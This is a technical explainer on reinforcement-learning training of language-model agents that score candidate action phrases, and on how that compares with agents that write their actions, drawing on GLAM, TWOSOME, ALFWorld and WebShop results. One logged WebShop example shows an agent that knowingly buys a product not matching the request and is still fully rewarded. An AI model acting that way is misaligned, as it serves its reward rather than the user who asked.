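The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Tan and colleagues set ε to 0.2, so an action with a positive advantage gains nothing more once its probability has risen by a fifth. From 50%, that point is 60%. From the 0.54% that raw scoring gives to taking the empty bowl when the agent needs it, that point is only 0.65%. If the clip were a strict limit, the action would need at least 25 rounds of data to reach 50%, compared with 11 from its word-normalised share of 7.01%. (It is not strict, because updates for other actions can also move this one.)

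The policy has no weights of its own, so any change has to pass through the tokens. With sₖ as the corrected score of phrase k, the gradient is

∇ log π(aₖ | x) = ∇sₖ − Σⱼ π(aⱼ | x) ∇sⱼ

Rewarding one phrase therefore raises its own token probabilities and lowers those of every other candidate in proportion to its share. Under word normalisation, each contribution is also divided by the number of words. If the agent picks up the tomato in the first kitchen decision and the advantage is 1, the tokens receive these pushes:

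| Action phrase | Share | Words | Push on each token's log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pick up the tomato" | 49.6% | 4 | +0.126 |
| "take the bowl" | 33.6% | 3 | −0.112 |
| "walk to the cutting board" | 16.6% | 5 | −0.033 |

With raw scores, the pushes would be +0.448, −0.447 and −0.001, so the update would barely affect the walking phrase. With the length correction, the update affects more of the phrases in the list.

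Training changes the probabilities of some tokens in a phrase more than others. "Ato" already follows "tom" 99% of the time, so its probability can barely rise, and most of the change falls on "pick" and "tom". Tokens shared by several candidates also change less, because raising one candidate pushes them up while lowering the others pushes them down. In the tomato and lettuce task, three candidates begin with "pick up the", and rewarding the tomato phrase pushes "pick" up by 0.077 and "tom" up by 0.174. Training on this task therefore mostly teaches the model which noun to choose.

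The probability in the ratio ρ has to be the one the agent used to choose its action. *CollabFlow* (2026), which trains collaborating agents by scoring every legal action string, points out that averaging token log probabilities defines a different policy from summing them. For example, if two actions have two tokens each and a probability of 1/2 apiece, averaging gives each a value of 0.71. These values add up to 1.41, so the program has to renormalise them over the list and use the result in the update. If it samples from word-normalised shares but updates on raw ones, it trains a different policy from the one that chose the actions.

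### Two training setups

| | GLAM | TWOSOME |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Flan-T5, 780 million parameters | LLaMA-7B |
| Weights that change | all of them | adapters with 4.2 million parameters |
| Input to the critic | the model's output at the start of its decoder | the model's output at the last token of the observation prompt |
| Score | sum of log probabilities | the same sum, or divided by tokens or words |
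| Length of training | 1.5 million steps | 50,000 to 500,000 steps, by task |
| Training runs | four on a mix of tasks | three for each task |

TWOSOME's adapters use a method called LoRA, or low-rank adaptation. The original weight matrix W₀ stays frozen, and the program adds a product of two thin matrices to it:

W = W₀ + BA

For example, if W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin side of B and A is 8, then B and A together have about 65,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W₀. The adapters are about 0.06% of LLaMA-7B's size, and a user can swap one set for another without changing the model.

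The product BA starts at zero, so the agent's first actions follow the original model's scores exactly. The critic starts with random weights, and a bad critic produces misleading advantages, so Tan and colleagues let it learn 20 to 50 times faster than the adapters. They also leave out dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. With dropout, the same action would get a different probability each time the program computed it, so ρ would differ from 1 before any learning.

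The optimiser divides by a running average of gradient sizes plus a small constant. They also found that with the default constant of 10⁻⁸, training was unstable and could end in undefined outputs, so they raised it to 10⁻⁵. The 16-bit number format is a likely cause of the instability, since it rounds 10⁻⁸ to zero.

### What GLAM's agent learned, and how fast

Carta and colleagues trained one agent on a random mix of five kinds of task, each in a single room with eight irrelevant objects. They compared it with three agents that had to learn from scratch:

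| Agent | Average success |
|---|---|
| Flan-T5, scoring the six commands | 80% after 250,000 steps, 90% after about 600,000 |
| The same architecture without pretraining, apart from its word embeddings, and with an action layer | under 20% after 1.5 million |
| DRRN, a network of about a million parameters often used for text games | under 20% after 1.5 million |
| PPO on the symbolic grid instead of text | almost 40% after 1.5 million |

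The comparison with the untrained copy of Flan-T5 shows how much pretraining contributes. It doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring method, because that copy chose its actions through a separate layer. In a further test, an untrained copy that did score phrases also failed, as expected, since its word probabilities were still random.

The 90% average is hard to interpret because Carta and colleagues also write that no agent mastered the tasks with two steps in a set order, and the locked door remained unsolved. If the five kinds of task were weighted equally, the agent would need to average at least 75% on those two to reach 90% overall. Either the weights were unequal or the agent often succeeded at tasks it had not mastered.

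They also tested the agent with longer lists of actions. For a task that needs only "turn left", "turn right" and "go forward", they added three commands that do nothing useful there, and then three more ("sleep", "do nothing" and "think"). Flan-T5 learned just as fast with nine commands as with three, probably because training lowered the scores of the useless phrases early on. The other agents slowed down. The test used two runs, and the six extra phrases were all plainly irrelevant. A list of kitchen actions with many plausible but wrong choices would be harder.

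Increasing the number of objects from 4 to 16 by adding irrelevant ones lowered the measure of learning speed by 14% for Flan-T5 and by 38% for the symbolic agent. Model size had a larger effect. An 80-million-parameter version of Flan-T5 learned much more slowly, and its final performance was lower.

### TWOSOME's success rates

Tan and colleagues tested each trained agent for 100 episodes in each of three training runs. The PPO column gives results for the small conventional network, which had action masks in the two household tasks.

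| Task | PPO | Untrained LLaMA-7B | No length correction | Token normalisation | Word normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato salad | 100% | 36% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| Tomato and lettuce salad | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Food Preparation | 100% | 81% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Entertainment | 33% | 45% | 67% | 100% | 100% |

Each 67% figure has a standard deviation of 47 points, which is what two runs at 100% and one at 0% produce. By the same arithmetic, the PPO network learned Entertainment perfectly in one run and failed completely in the other two. The unnormalised agent failed in 2 of its 12 runs and the word-normalised agent in none. If two of those 24 runs were going to fail under either kind of scoring, both would be unnormalised runs by chance about a quarter of the time, so this table alone can't show that the length correction helps.

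It is based more on how training went. With word normalisation, the agent reached the best policy after about 10,000 steps on the tomato salad and 80,000 on the harder one, where the PPO network needed more than 500,000. Token normalisation also reached 100% everywhere but learned more slowly in the kitchen. The unnormalised agent often learned quickly at first because several of the right phrases are short, but then had the sudden drops in reward mentioned earlier.

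The tomato and lettuce salad was the only task without such a drop, but the paper contradicts itself about it. The appendix concludes from the action scores that the unnormalised method "has a poor performance in this task", yet the table reports 100% success for all three runs. The appendix may be discussing probabilities before training, in which case its conclusion about the trained agent was a failed prediction. Or the agent may have wasted actions, which the success rate doesn't measure. An agent that delivers an empty bowl five times before serving the right salad counts as fully successful, despite losing 0.5 in penalties. Either way, a very low starting probability did not prevent the agent from learning the task.

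The comparison with PPO also reflects some difference in tuning. For the language-model agent, Tan and colleagues list 20 combinations of settings to search in the kitchen and 40 in the household, not counting the length of training. For the PPO network they list eight. They report one chosen combination per task for the language-model agent, and that combination may suit one kind of scoring better than another.

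### Transfer to eight other tasks

Tan and colleagues then tested the word-normalised household agents on eight tasks they had not trained on. Four replace the pancake with another food. Two keep the same sequence of steps but use a dishwasher or a washing machine. In the last two, the agents trained on Food Preparation and Entertainment swap tasks.

| Test | Success, trained | Success, untrained | Return, trained | Return, untrained |
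|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese, hamburger, apple pie, pizza | 100% each | 64% to 85% | 0.77 each | 0.17 to 0.23 |
| Washing a plate | 100% | 65% | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| Laundry | 100% | 35% | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| Entertainment, after training on Food Preparation | 97% | 4% | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Food Preparation, after training on Entertainment | 77% | 66% | 0.26 | 0.20 |

The returns are more informative than the success rates because they also depend on how many steps the agent took. With a discount factor of 0.95, a reward of 1 on the sixth step is worth 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77, so the trained agent took the shortest route almost every time in the first six tests. In Entertainment, the shortest route has 11 steps and would give a return of 0.60. The agent's return of 0.43 at 97% success corresponds to about 17 steps, which is still impressive for a task it had never practised.

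The reverse swap shows little transfer. The agent trained on Entertainment took roughly 22 steps to heat a pancake when it succeeded, and the untrained model took about 24. Their success rates differed by 11 points over 100 episodes each, which could be chance.

The untrained model's baseline scores also differ between the two tables. It completes Food Preparation 66% of the time in this table and 81% in the earlier one, and Entertainment 4% of the time here and 45% there. The cause is unclear, though a different script or length correction might explain it. Compared with the earlier baseline, training on Entertainment made the agent no better at Food Preparation, and the transfer to Entertainment is still large but smaller than when measured from 4%.

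Training on household tasks did little harm to LLaMA-7B's general abilities. Its scores on three tests of everyday reasoning stayed level or rose by a point. On MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, the model trained on the Entertainment task scored 30%, down from 33% before training. Tan and colleagues don't consider this a significant loss, but LLaMA-7B started only eight points above the 25% expected from guessing.

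### New nouns work and new commands fail

None of those eight tests changes the verbs of familiar commands or the layout of the prompt. Carta and colleagues did change the words themselves. They took agents trained on the five kinds of task and ran 1,000 test episodes for each of two training runs:

| Change | Trained agent | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns absent from training, such as "tree" | no loss | |
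| Invented objects, such as a "faze dax" | 13% lower | |
| A new task, picking up two objects in order | 12% | untrained 7%, random 5% |
| Synonyms for the commands, such as "move ahead" for "go forward" | 12%, a drop of 87% | untrained 1% |
| Everything in French, on the simplest task | 2% | random 30% |

The agent can walk to an object whose name it has never seen, because the goal and the observation use the same word and the agent only has to match them. It learned to use phrases such as "two steps left", which stay the same when the nouns change.

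Commands are different because training acts directly on their tokens. PPO raised the probability of "go forward" in situations that call for it, but the reward didn't require the probability of "move ahead" to rise too. It did rise a little, since the trained agent did better with synonyms than the untrained one, but not nearly enough to prevent a drop in performance. The new phrases may also have started at a disadvantage because of their length and frequency, which GLAM's raw scores don't correct for. Carta and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting on the action vocabulary.

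The French result is worse than random, so the agent must be making a consistent error. An agent that moves at random in a small room often reaches its target by chance, but one that strongly prefers the wrong command, such as turning left at every step, never does. Flan-T5 was pretrained on French text, among other data, and can translate simple sentences, so unfamiliarity with French does not explain the failure.

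A related test compared learning by trial and error with learning by imitation. On the task of walking to an object, the agent trained with PPO succeeded 82% of the time. Copies of Flan-T5 trained to imitate 400,000 recorded steps reached 69% when the steps came from the PPO agent and 73% when they came from a program that never fails. The program's imitator may have fallen short of perfection because the demonstrations contained no mistakes to recover from. With invented object names, the PPO agent scored 74%, its imitator 70% and the program's imitator 63%. Carta and colleagues conclude that PPO is more robust than imitating the perfect program, but the drops of 8 and 10 points are too similar to support that, given margins of 7 or 8 points on the imitators' scores.

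### Overfitting to the format of the prompt

Aissi and colleagues kept the commands fixed and changed only how the prompt presents the same information. They used four formats:

- P0 puts the possible actions, goal, observation and inventory on separate lines, in that order.
- P1 has the same parts in a different order.
- P2 encloses each part in opening and closing tags.
- P3 is a paragraph of ordinary prose.

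The agents trained for 500,000 steps in BabyAI-Text and in TWC-Medium, a text game in which the agent puts misplaced household objects where they belong. Each setup had five runs, and the scores used token normalisation.

In TWC-Medium, Flan-T5 models with 78 and 780 million parameters exceeded 90% on the format they had trained with, from at most 45% before training. When the prompt changed from P0 to P3, success fell by more than 30%. In BabyAI-Text, changing from P0 to P2 did similar damage. Two larger models, trained only on P0 in the tidying game, were affected too:

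| Model | P0 | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 2.7 billion parameters | 93% | 89% | 84% | 74% |
| LLaMA-7B | 90% | 72% | 75% | 79% |

LLaMA-7B lost 18 points when only the order of the parts changed. Success rates also don't capture all of the damage. In one example with tags, the agent alternated between two actions four times before finishing the task.

The models' internal representations may explain this. Aissi and colleagues compared them by cosine similarity and found that, in the smallest model, they reflected the layout of the prompt far more than the state of the house. Different situations in the same format had a similarity of 0.99, while the same situation in different formats had a similarity of 0.38. Training with PPO changed neither figure much, even when it used all four formats.

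This overfitting is harmless if the script never changes. It matters when a designer improves the prompt after training, moves the agent to a new environment, or takes a high success rate as evidence that the model has learned how the environment works.

#### Pulling the formats together

Their remedy adds a second term to the training loss. For a situation s, another situation s′, and two formats i and j, the term is

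C = max(0, Δ(zᵢ(s), zⱼ(s)) − Δ(zᵢ(s), zᵢ(s′)) + 1)

where z is the model's representation of a prompt and Δ is the squared distance between two representations. Suppose that the same situation in two formats is 4 apart, while two different situations in one format are only 0.5 apart. The loss is then 4 − 0.5 + 1 = 4.5. It reaches zero once the two versions of one situation are closer together than the two situations, by a margin of 1. The program multiplies the average of these terms by 0.5 and adds it to the PPO loss.

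The agent still acts and collects reward only with P0, and the other formats serve only for comparison. Aissi and colleagues apply the term to the representation of the prompt's first token, which worked much better than averaging over all tokens. In models that process text from left to right, that representation can't include information from later tokens, so the researchers add a special token that attends to the whole prompt.

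| Average success | Untrained | PPO on P0 | PPO on all four formats | PPO on P0 with the added term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TWC-Medium, 78 million | 28% | 80% | 88% | 94% |
| TWC-Medium, 780 million | 38% | 83% | 87% | 89% |
| BabyAI-Text, 78 million | 25% | 38% | 49% | 52% |
| BabyAI-Text, 780 million | 41% | 63% | 85% | 82% |

These averages cover formats P0 to P3, all of which the added term had used. A fairer test is a fifth format with new section names, a new order and some extra context. On this format in TWC-Medium, agents trained with the added term reached 92% with the 78-million-parameter Flan-T5, compared with 77% for those trained on all four formats. The scores were 86% and 80% with the 780-million-parameter Flan-T5, and 76% and 66% with the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo. The gain is clearest for the smallest model. In BabyAI-Text, the differences between the two methods are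 small compared with the variation between runs, so mixing formats, which is easier to set up, does about as well there.

The added term also improved answers to questions about the household. Accuracy at naming the object needed for a chore rose from 49% to 63%, and accuracy at counting the objects in a place rose from 9% to 52%. With ordinary PPO on P0, these were 49% and 13%, so an agent can complete nine in ten tidying tasks and still rarely count the objects on a shelf correctly.

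### Later methods for training on action probabilities

PPO learns only from recent actions and then discards the data, which is wasteful when every action needs several passes through a language model. *SAC-GLAM* (2024) replaces PPO with soft actor-critic, which can reuse stored experience. It also relabels failures as successes at other goals. If the agent was supposed to reach the red box but ended up at the blue ball, the attempt becomes a successful example of going to the blue ball. In an environment with many goals, SAC-GLAM outperformed GLAM with less experience and took about the same computing time.

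*MAGELLAN* (2025) uses that method to train Flan-T5 with 248 million parameters in Little-Zoo, a text world whose goals combine every instruction with every object. Many combinations are impossible, so the agent predicts which goals it is making progress on and practises those. In *HERAKLES* (2025), a language model with LoRA adapters chooses a skill and a small network carries it out. During training, each skill's estimated success rate serves as the affordance estimate and determines whether the skill joins the list.

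*Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues, 2025) applies PPO to a harder search problem. A simulated robot must fetch a particular object, such as a cup, from a home where it first has to find the cups and ask which one the user means. At each step, a model with half a billion parameters chooses among 116 skills or asks a question. It generates the action under a token mask instead of scoring the whole list. The mask distorts the policy, as described earlier, but training can adapt to that.

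The robot sees camera images and needs a long memory. An image normally takes 729 tokens, so 32 past images would take about 23,000. The model compresses each image to four tokens, for a total of 128.

Whether training worked depended on the reward. During training, another language model with access to the simulator's full state listed the subgoals and useful questions for each task.

| Reward or method | Familiar tasks in new homes | New kinds of ambiguity in new homes |
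|---|---|---|
| PPO, reward only for success | 0% | 0% |
| PPO, reward for success and subgoals | 34.9% | 16.5% |
| PPO, reward for useful questions as well | 89.8% | 65.2% |
| Imitation of about 40,000 successful runs | 48.2% | 34.1% |
| GPT-4o with camera images, not trained for the task | 25.2% | 19.8% |

The agent doesn't need the hidden information after training, so this is a practical way to give partial credit under partial observability. But its success fell by about 25 points on tasks that needed more questions than any in training.

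The program does not need to sample when the list is short and it can look up the reward of every option. In *Why Sample What You Can Enumerate?* (2026), a language model decides which of four genomics tools to use for a question. The method, FGPO, trains on the exact average over all 16 possible subsets of tools. It uses token normalisation because the shortest string stands for using no tool. It also rewards spreading probability over the options, so that the policy continues to distinguish between questions.

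When all 16 options were scored at test time, FGPO reached 51.8, GRPO (a common method that learns from sampled answers) reached 45.1, and imitation reached 39.3. All three scored slightly higher when the model wrote its answer freely. A kitchen agent can't use FGPO directly, because it only sees the outcome of the action it took.

### A test protocol

Carta and colleagues' agent would have looked robust if they had tested only new nouns, and fragile if they had tested only new commands. A useful evaluation separates the two and sets the material aside before training starts:

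- **Prompt formats.** Hold out at least two, one with the parts in a different order and one in ordinary prose. Neither should appear in the PPO data or in a contrastive loss.
- **Commands.** Write a synonym for each action phrase. Match the number of words, and score the synonyms with the untrained model first, so that a phrase with a poor starting score doesn't look like a failure to generalise.
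- **Objects.** Hold out some real nouns and add a few invented ones. Include an object that needs different handling, since exchanging a pancake for a pizza changes nothing in the plan.

The tests should change one of these at a time, then all of them together. Every test should also include the untrained model and an agent that chooses at random, with the same script and length correction throughout. Comparison with the random agent showed that 2% in French is worse than chance.

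An evaluation should use at least five training runs and report each one, because an average success rate of 67% can include a run that failed completely. With 100 test episodes, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, which falls to about 3 points with 1,000 episodes. The evaluation should also record the number of steps and of penalised actions.

The fix depends on which changes make the agent fail. If it fails on a new format, it can be trained on several formats or with the contrastive term added. If it fails on synonyms, varying the action phrases during training may help for the same reason. If it fails only on new objects, it makes sense to check the wording of the observations first, because the agent may be relying on a particular noun instead of matching the goal to the scene.

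## Choosing between scoring actions and letting the model write them

Many of the language-model agents that researchers train in 2026 write their actions as text instead of scoring candidate phrases. The program lists the allowed actions in the prompt, the model reasons in text and writes its choice between tags, and the program reads the choice from the tags. This works with any model that produces text, and it lets the model reason before it acts. However, the model may write an action that isn't on the list, and the designer no longer gets a probability for each candidate.

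### A prompt with a list of actions

Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TAPO*, print the prompt that they used to train agents in ALFWorld, the household tasks in text form mentioned earlier. Its parts come in this order:

1. a sentence that calls the model an expert agent, followed by the task
2. the number of steps taken so far, with the most recent observations and actions
3. the current observation
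4. the admissible actions, which are the commands that ALFWorld will execute at that moment
5. an instruction to reason step by step between a pair of "think" tags
6. an instruction to choose an admissible action and write it between a pair of "action" tags

*Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein, 2025) describes this kind of agent formally. A template turns the observation into a prompt, and the model samples a text c. An extraction function ψ(c) then returns an action, or the symbol ⊥ if the text contains no valid action. The designer also needs a recovery rule for ⊥, such as doing nothing or acting at random.

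Training usually adds a penalty for invalid actions. In a game where reaching the goal earns 1, Dilkes and colleagues subtract 0.5 for each invalid action and another 0.5 for each missing or misplaced tag. Li, Peng and colleagues subtract 0.1, against a reward of 10 for success. Likelihood scoring needs no such penalties, because the program never has to interpret text written by the model.

An agent that writes its actions can still become very good. In tests by Li, Peng and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B completed 14.8% of ALFWorld tasks before training and 93.6% after the best version of their training. Without training on the tasks, GPT-4o completed 48.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 60.3%, though both are now old models. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also trains agents that write their actions in ALFWorld. In one of its examples, the task was to put a cooled pot on a stove, and the agents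 repeatedly washed the pot. A list of valid actions wouldn't prevent this mistake, because washing the pot is a valid action even though it doesn't cool the pot.

### How often a written action fails

*Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of listing the admissible actions in the prompt. The researchers ran Qwen2.5-7B in ALFWorld with up to 30 steps per episode and 64 attempts at each task. One prompt listed the admissible actions, and the other gave only 11 command patterns, such as "go to (receptacle)". A step counted as a failure if the environment executed nothing, whether because the program could not read the answer, the command was ungrammatical, or the situation did not allow the command.

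They also tested three versions of the model trained to predict what the agent would observe after a given action. The first earned a reward for predictions close to the true observation, the second for predictions close to an observation from an unrelated step, and the third by coin flip.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Failed steps, with list | Success in one attempt, with list | Failed steps, no list | Success in one attempt, no list |
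|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 63.28% | 11.48% | 98.38% | 0.02% |
| Trained on true observations | 19.35% | 37.30% | 65.32% | 8.95% |
| Trained on mismatched observations | 14.27% | 34.55% | 49.61% | 14.52% |
| Trained on coin-flip rewards | 19.50% | 30.41% | 55.73% | 14.34% |

The untrained model got roughly 11 actions executed per episode with the list, compared with about one every two episodes without it. Even with the list, almost two in three of its steps produced no executed action. Scoring the listed commands would remove these failures, since ALFWorld executes every command on the list. Che and colleagues did not let an agent act on scores, so they did not test whether it would complete more tasks.

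Training on coin-flip rewards, which carry no information about the environment, cut failed steps from 63% to under 20% when the prompt had a list. Many of the untrained model's failures therefore probably came from how it wrote its answers rather than from a lack of knowledge about how the household works.

*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) includes logs with failures of this kind. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, Llama-3.1-8B was looking for a makeup palette. It copied the placeholder for a search query instead of filling in search terms, and two steps later it joined two commands with "and". At the end, it wrote that the results did not match the request but bought the product anyway, which earned the full reward.

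Their ALFWorld log also gives a reason to doubt the 0.02%. In the log, the command for putting an apple in the bin is "move apple 2 to garbagecan 1", but the prompt without a list in Che and colleagues' test gives the pattern as "put (object) in/on (receptacle)". If both groups used the same version of ALFWorld, the untrained model was following a pattern that the environment rejects. Without the list, it completed only tasks that involved looking at an object under a lamp, which don't require putting anything down. The trained versions had seen the real commands in their training data. A wrong pattern could explain the near-zero success rate, but not why 98% of all steps failed, since most steps need other commands.

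### Scoring before and after the reasoning

Che and colleagues also compared the two ways of choosing at 710 fixed decision points, all with the list in the prompt. For direct scoring, they placed the opening action tag at the start of the model's answer and scored the listed actions without a length correction. For reasoned choices, they let the model write 64 full answers at each point and counted how often it ended with each action. They then measured how far two versions of the model agreed:

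overlap(p, q) = Σₐ min(p(a), q(a))

For example, if one version gives two actions 70% and 30% and another gives them 50% each, the overlap is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8.

Under direct scoring, the trained and untrained versions had similar preferences. After written reasoning, the three trained versions agreed more closely with one another and moved away from the untrained model. Someone who checked only the direct scores would have concluded that training barely affected the choice of action, although success in a single attempt had roughly tripled.

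The reasoning also changed. The share of steps on which the model proposed an action and then abandoned it rose from 6.0% to 11.7%, both with true observations and with coin-flip rewards. Another language model labeled the steps, and a review confirmed only 40 of 60 labels, so the exact rates are uncertain.

Part of the shift may come from writing valid commands more often rather than from better judgement. When the model reasons first, the comparison includes unreadable answers and commands that are not on the list, while direct scoring excludes both. A trained model that had learned only to write acceptable commands would therefore also show a shift from a model that fails on 63% of its steps.

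Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?*, reached a different result. They trained agents on examples of reasoning followed by an action, and also with reinforcement learning. At successive points in training, they compared the action the model wrote after reasoning with the one it wrote without reasoning, when its answer began with the opening action tag. Both improved in parallel, so the reasoned actions stayed better but their lead did not grow, either on validation data or in success on unseen ALFWorld tasks.

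They then replaced the model's reasoning with text supporting a different action. Later versions were more likely to ignore the substituted text and keep the action they would have written immediately. So the model relied more on the prompt as training went on, even though every training example included reasoning.

The two studies probably differ because they trained the model to do different things. Liu, Wang and colleagues trained it to produce actions, which can strengthen a direct link from prompt to action. Che and colleagues trained it only to predict observations, so the training did not directly target the probabilities of the commands. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested this kind of explanation by removing the training signal from the action tokens in some examples. Performance on unfamiliar tasks improved in most combinations of environment and model size.

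An agent trained to reason before acting may therefore also have become better at acting without reasoning. Scoring the candidate list without reasoning is worth testing on some held-out decisions, because skipping the reasoning saves most of the computation in each step. An agent whose training did not cover its actions is less likely to have improved this way.

### What a score means once the model has reasoned

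When the model reasons first, the probability of an action is an average over every text it might have written on the way. If z stands for one such text, then

P(a | x) = Σ_z P(z | x) · P(a | x, z)

Scoring the candidates after one piece of reasoning gives only P(a | x, z), the probability of each action given that text. This can be very far from the action's average probability over all the reasoning the model could have written.

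Suppose an agent is looking for an apple that could be in the fridge or the cabinet. In 60% of cases its reasoning favours the fridge, and "open the fridge" then has a probability of 98%. In the other 40% its reasoning favours the cabinet, and "open the fridge" has a probability of 3%. The agent's overall probability of opening the fridge is 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.60, but any single score would make it look almost certain either to open the fridge or not to.

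Like the raw kitchen scores, scores this extreme would also outweigh most affordance estimates. The system therefore has to account for feasibility before the model reasons, for instance by filtering the list of candidates or adding a sentence about feasibility to the prompt.

One can estimate the average by sampling, as Che and colleagues did. With 64 answers, an estimate of 60% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. In the fridge example, averaging the scores from the 64 answers instead of counting the final actions hardly reduces this error, because nearly all the variation comes from the reasoning. Sampling also often misses rare actions, which scoring finds in one pass. An action with a probability of 0.5%, about what LLaMA-7B gave to taking the empty bowl, would be missing from all 64 answers 73% of the time.

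The same sum also complicates training. PPO on scored phrases can compute its probability ratio exactly, but when the model reasons before acting, nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible texts. Methods such as GRPO therefore treat the whole answer as the action and adjust the probability of every token in it. Dilkes and colleagues, for example, give every token in an episode the same credit, based on the episode's total reward, so a pointless sentence before a good action gets as much credit as the action.

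### When several outputs lead to one action

An agent that writes its actions has another gap between text and behaviour, because the program may turn many different outputs into the same command. This matters in off-policy evaluation, which estimates how well a new agent would do from the logs of an older one. A standard method weights each logged episode by how much more probable its actions are under the new agent than under the old, so it needs the probability of every action. Liu, Xiong and colleagues write this probability as

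π(a | h) = Σᵤ P(u | h) · Γ(a | h, u)

where h is the history, u is the model's raw output, and Γ is the probability that the program converts u into command a. The sum covers every output that ends up as that command, which is too many to list. They therefore score one standard wording of the command and describe the result as a proxy.

Their ALFWorld log shows how much the command that runs can differ from the one the model wrote. The agent was standing at the bin with an apple and wrote "go to garbagecan 1." with a full stop. ALFWorld doesn't offer a command to go where the agent already is, so the output matched none of the 29 admissible commands, and the program looked for the one that shared the most words with it. "Go to cabinet 1" and "move apple 2 to garbagecan 1" each shared two, and the program chose "go to cabinet 1" because it came first in the list. The agent walked to the cabinet,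 returned to the bin at the next step, and then threw the apple away.

The full stop kept "1." from matching "1", but removing it would not have broken the tie, because both commands would then have shared three words. The problem was that the repair rule guessed a command. Reporting the invalid command to the model would have been safer.

Suppose the model had a 2% chance of writing "go to cabinet 1" in that state and a 30% chance of writing the sentence about the bin. The agent would then go to the cabinet 32% of the time, 16 times the 2% obtained by scoring only the standard wording. These errors multiply over an episode. If the proxy were wrong by a factor of 2 in the same direction at each of ten steps, the episode's weight would be wrong by a factor of 1,024.

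An agent that samples from likelihood scores doesn't have this gap, because the program has already computed the exact probability of every action. The log should store these probabilities, because recomputing them later requires the same model, prompt, candidate list and length correction. For an agent that writes its actions, the log should store both the raw output and the command that the environment executed.

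### Which models provide token probabilities

Scoring full phrases is straightforward with open-weight models, which designers can download and run themselves. The program can read the probability of any token at any position, as Che and colleagues did with Qwen2.5-7B. A company that hosts an open-weight model may not provide these probabilities.

Commercial models provide token probabilities less reliably. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* warns that support for parameters differs between models, particularly newer reasoning models. One user of OpenAI's developer forum wrote in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* that no reasoning model had provided token probabilities since o1-preview. In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users did get them from later models, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, with reasoning switched off. Requesting two or more alternative tokens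 at each position caused server errors on several of these models. A later request for 20 alternatives worked on GPT-5.4 but failed on GPT-5.4-mini.

Google moved in the opposite direction. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced token probabilities for Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. A year later, the developer J_Kvt reported on Google's forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, that the newer models no longer returned them, and a reply confirmed that this was intended for all 3.X models. J_Kvt could still get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but a user in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* had lost them on 2.5 as well.

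Forum posts are weak evidence, and these services change within months, so the only safe check is a test request to the exact model. The test should include a request for the probabilities of several alternative tokens, because the probability of the token the model wrote doesn't determine the probability of each alternative.

Even a service that returns alternatives may not allow phrase scoring, because it gives the probabilities of tokens that the model writes, and scoring needs those of a phrase that the program supplies. A designer can instead use the letter labels described earlier and read the alternatives at the position of the answer. With 20 alternatives, this covers at most 20 actions, and fewer if other tokens take some of the places. If an action's letter is missing from the list, the designer knows only that its probability is no higher than the lowest one returned.

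### Choosing a method

The two approaches can also be combined by letting the model reason in text before the program scores the candidates. The program stops the model at the end of its reasoning, adds the opening action tag and scores each candidate from there, so the agent always picks from the list. CB-Agent, the ALFWorld agent described with the length corrections, worked roughly like this. Even without its learned adjustment, it did far better than the 14.8% for untrained Qwen2.5-7B writing its own actions, but it used newer models and different prompts, so the difference can't be credited to scoring alone.

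Yue and colleagues build the same idea into the model. The model reasons in ordinary text until it selects a special action that hands control to an external environment, such as a calculator. Until the environment returns control, the softmax covers only that environment's actions. The method needs no parser, and the model sees the result of each action before choosing the next. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, the method beat those that write their actions as text by 26.3%. It requires new output units and training, so it can be used only with access to the weights.

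| Situation | Method |
|---|---|
| The model provides no token probabilities | Print the list, let the model write, and reject anything that isn't on it |
| The service returns several alternatives, and there are fewer than about 20 actions | Label the actions with letters and read the letters' probabilities |
| Open weights, a short list, and decisions that follow from the current scene | Score the list directly |
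| Open weights, a short list, and decisions that take several steps of thought | Let the model reason, then score the list |
| Thousands of actions, or actions that contain free text such as a search query | Let the model write, or have it propose a shortlist and score that |
| Training or evaluation needs the exact probability of every action | Score the list directly, without reasoning |
| The agent must reason, and rough probabilities are enough | Sample many answers and count the actions |

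When two rows apply, the one about access to the model takes priority, because nothing else can make up for missing probabilities. The need for exact probabilities comes second, because it rules out reasoning in text before the choice.

The better choice depends partly on whether the designer wants to save computation or time. ALFWorld's 29 commands total perhaps 200 tokens, which a program can score together after reading the prompt once. The untrained model in Che and colleagues' test wrote an average of 113 tokens per step, one after another. Scoring therefore takes more arithmetic here but much less time. Counting failed steps changes the comparison, because only 37% of that model's steps led to an executed action, so it wrote about 113 / 0.37 ≈ 305 tokens per executed action. The version trained on true observations wrote 122 tokens per step but failed less often, so it wrote about 150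 tokens per executed action.

Reasoning before scoring takes the most computation per step, since the model has to write the reasoning and then score the candidates. Before choosing it, a designer can run all three methods on the same few dozen decisions with known answers and compare the number of right actions, the number of failed steps and the seconds per decision. If direct scoring picks the right action nearly as often as reasoning before scoring does, the agent can score directly and write out reasoning only when the top two candidates have close scores.
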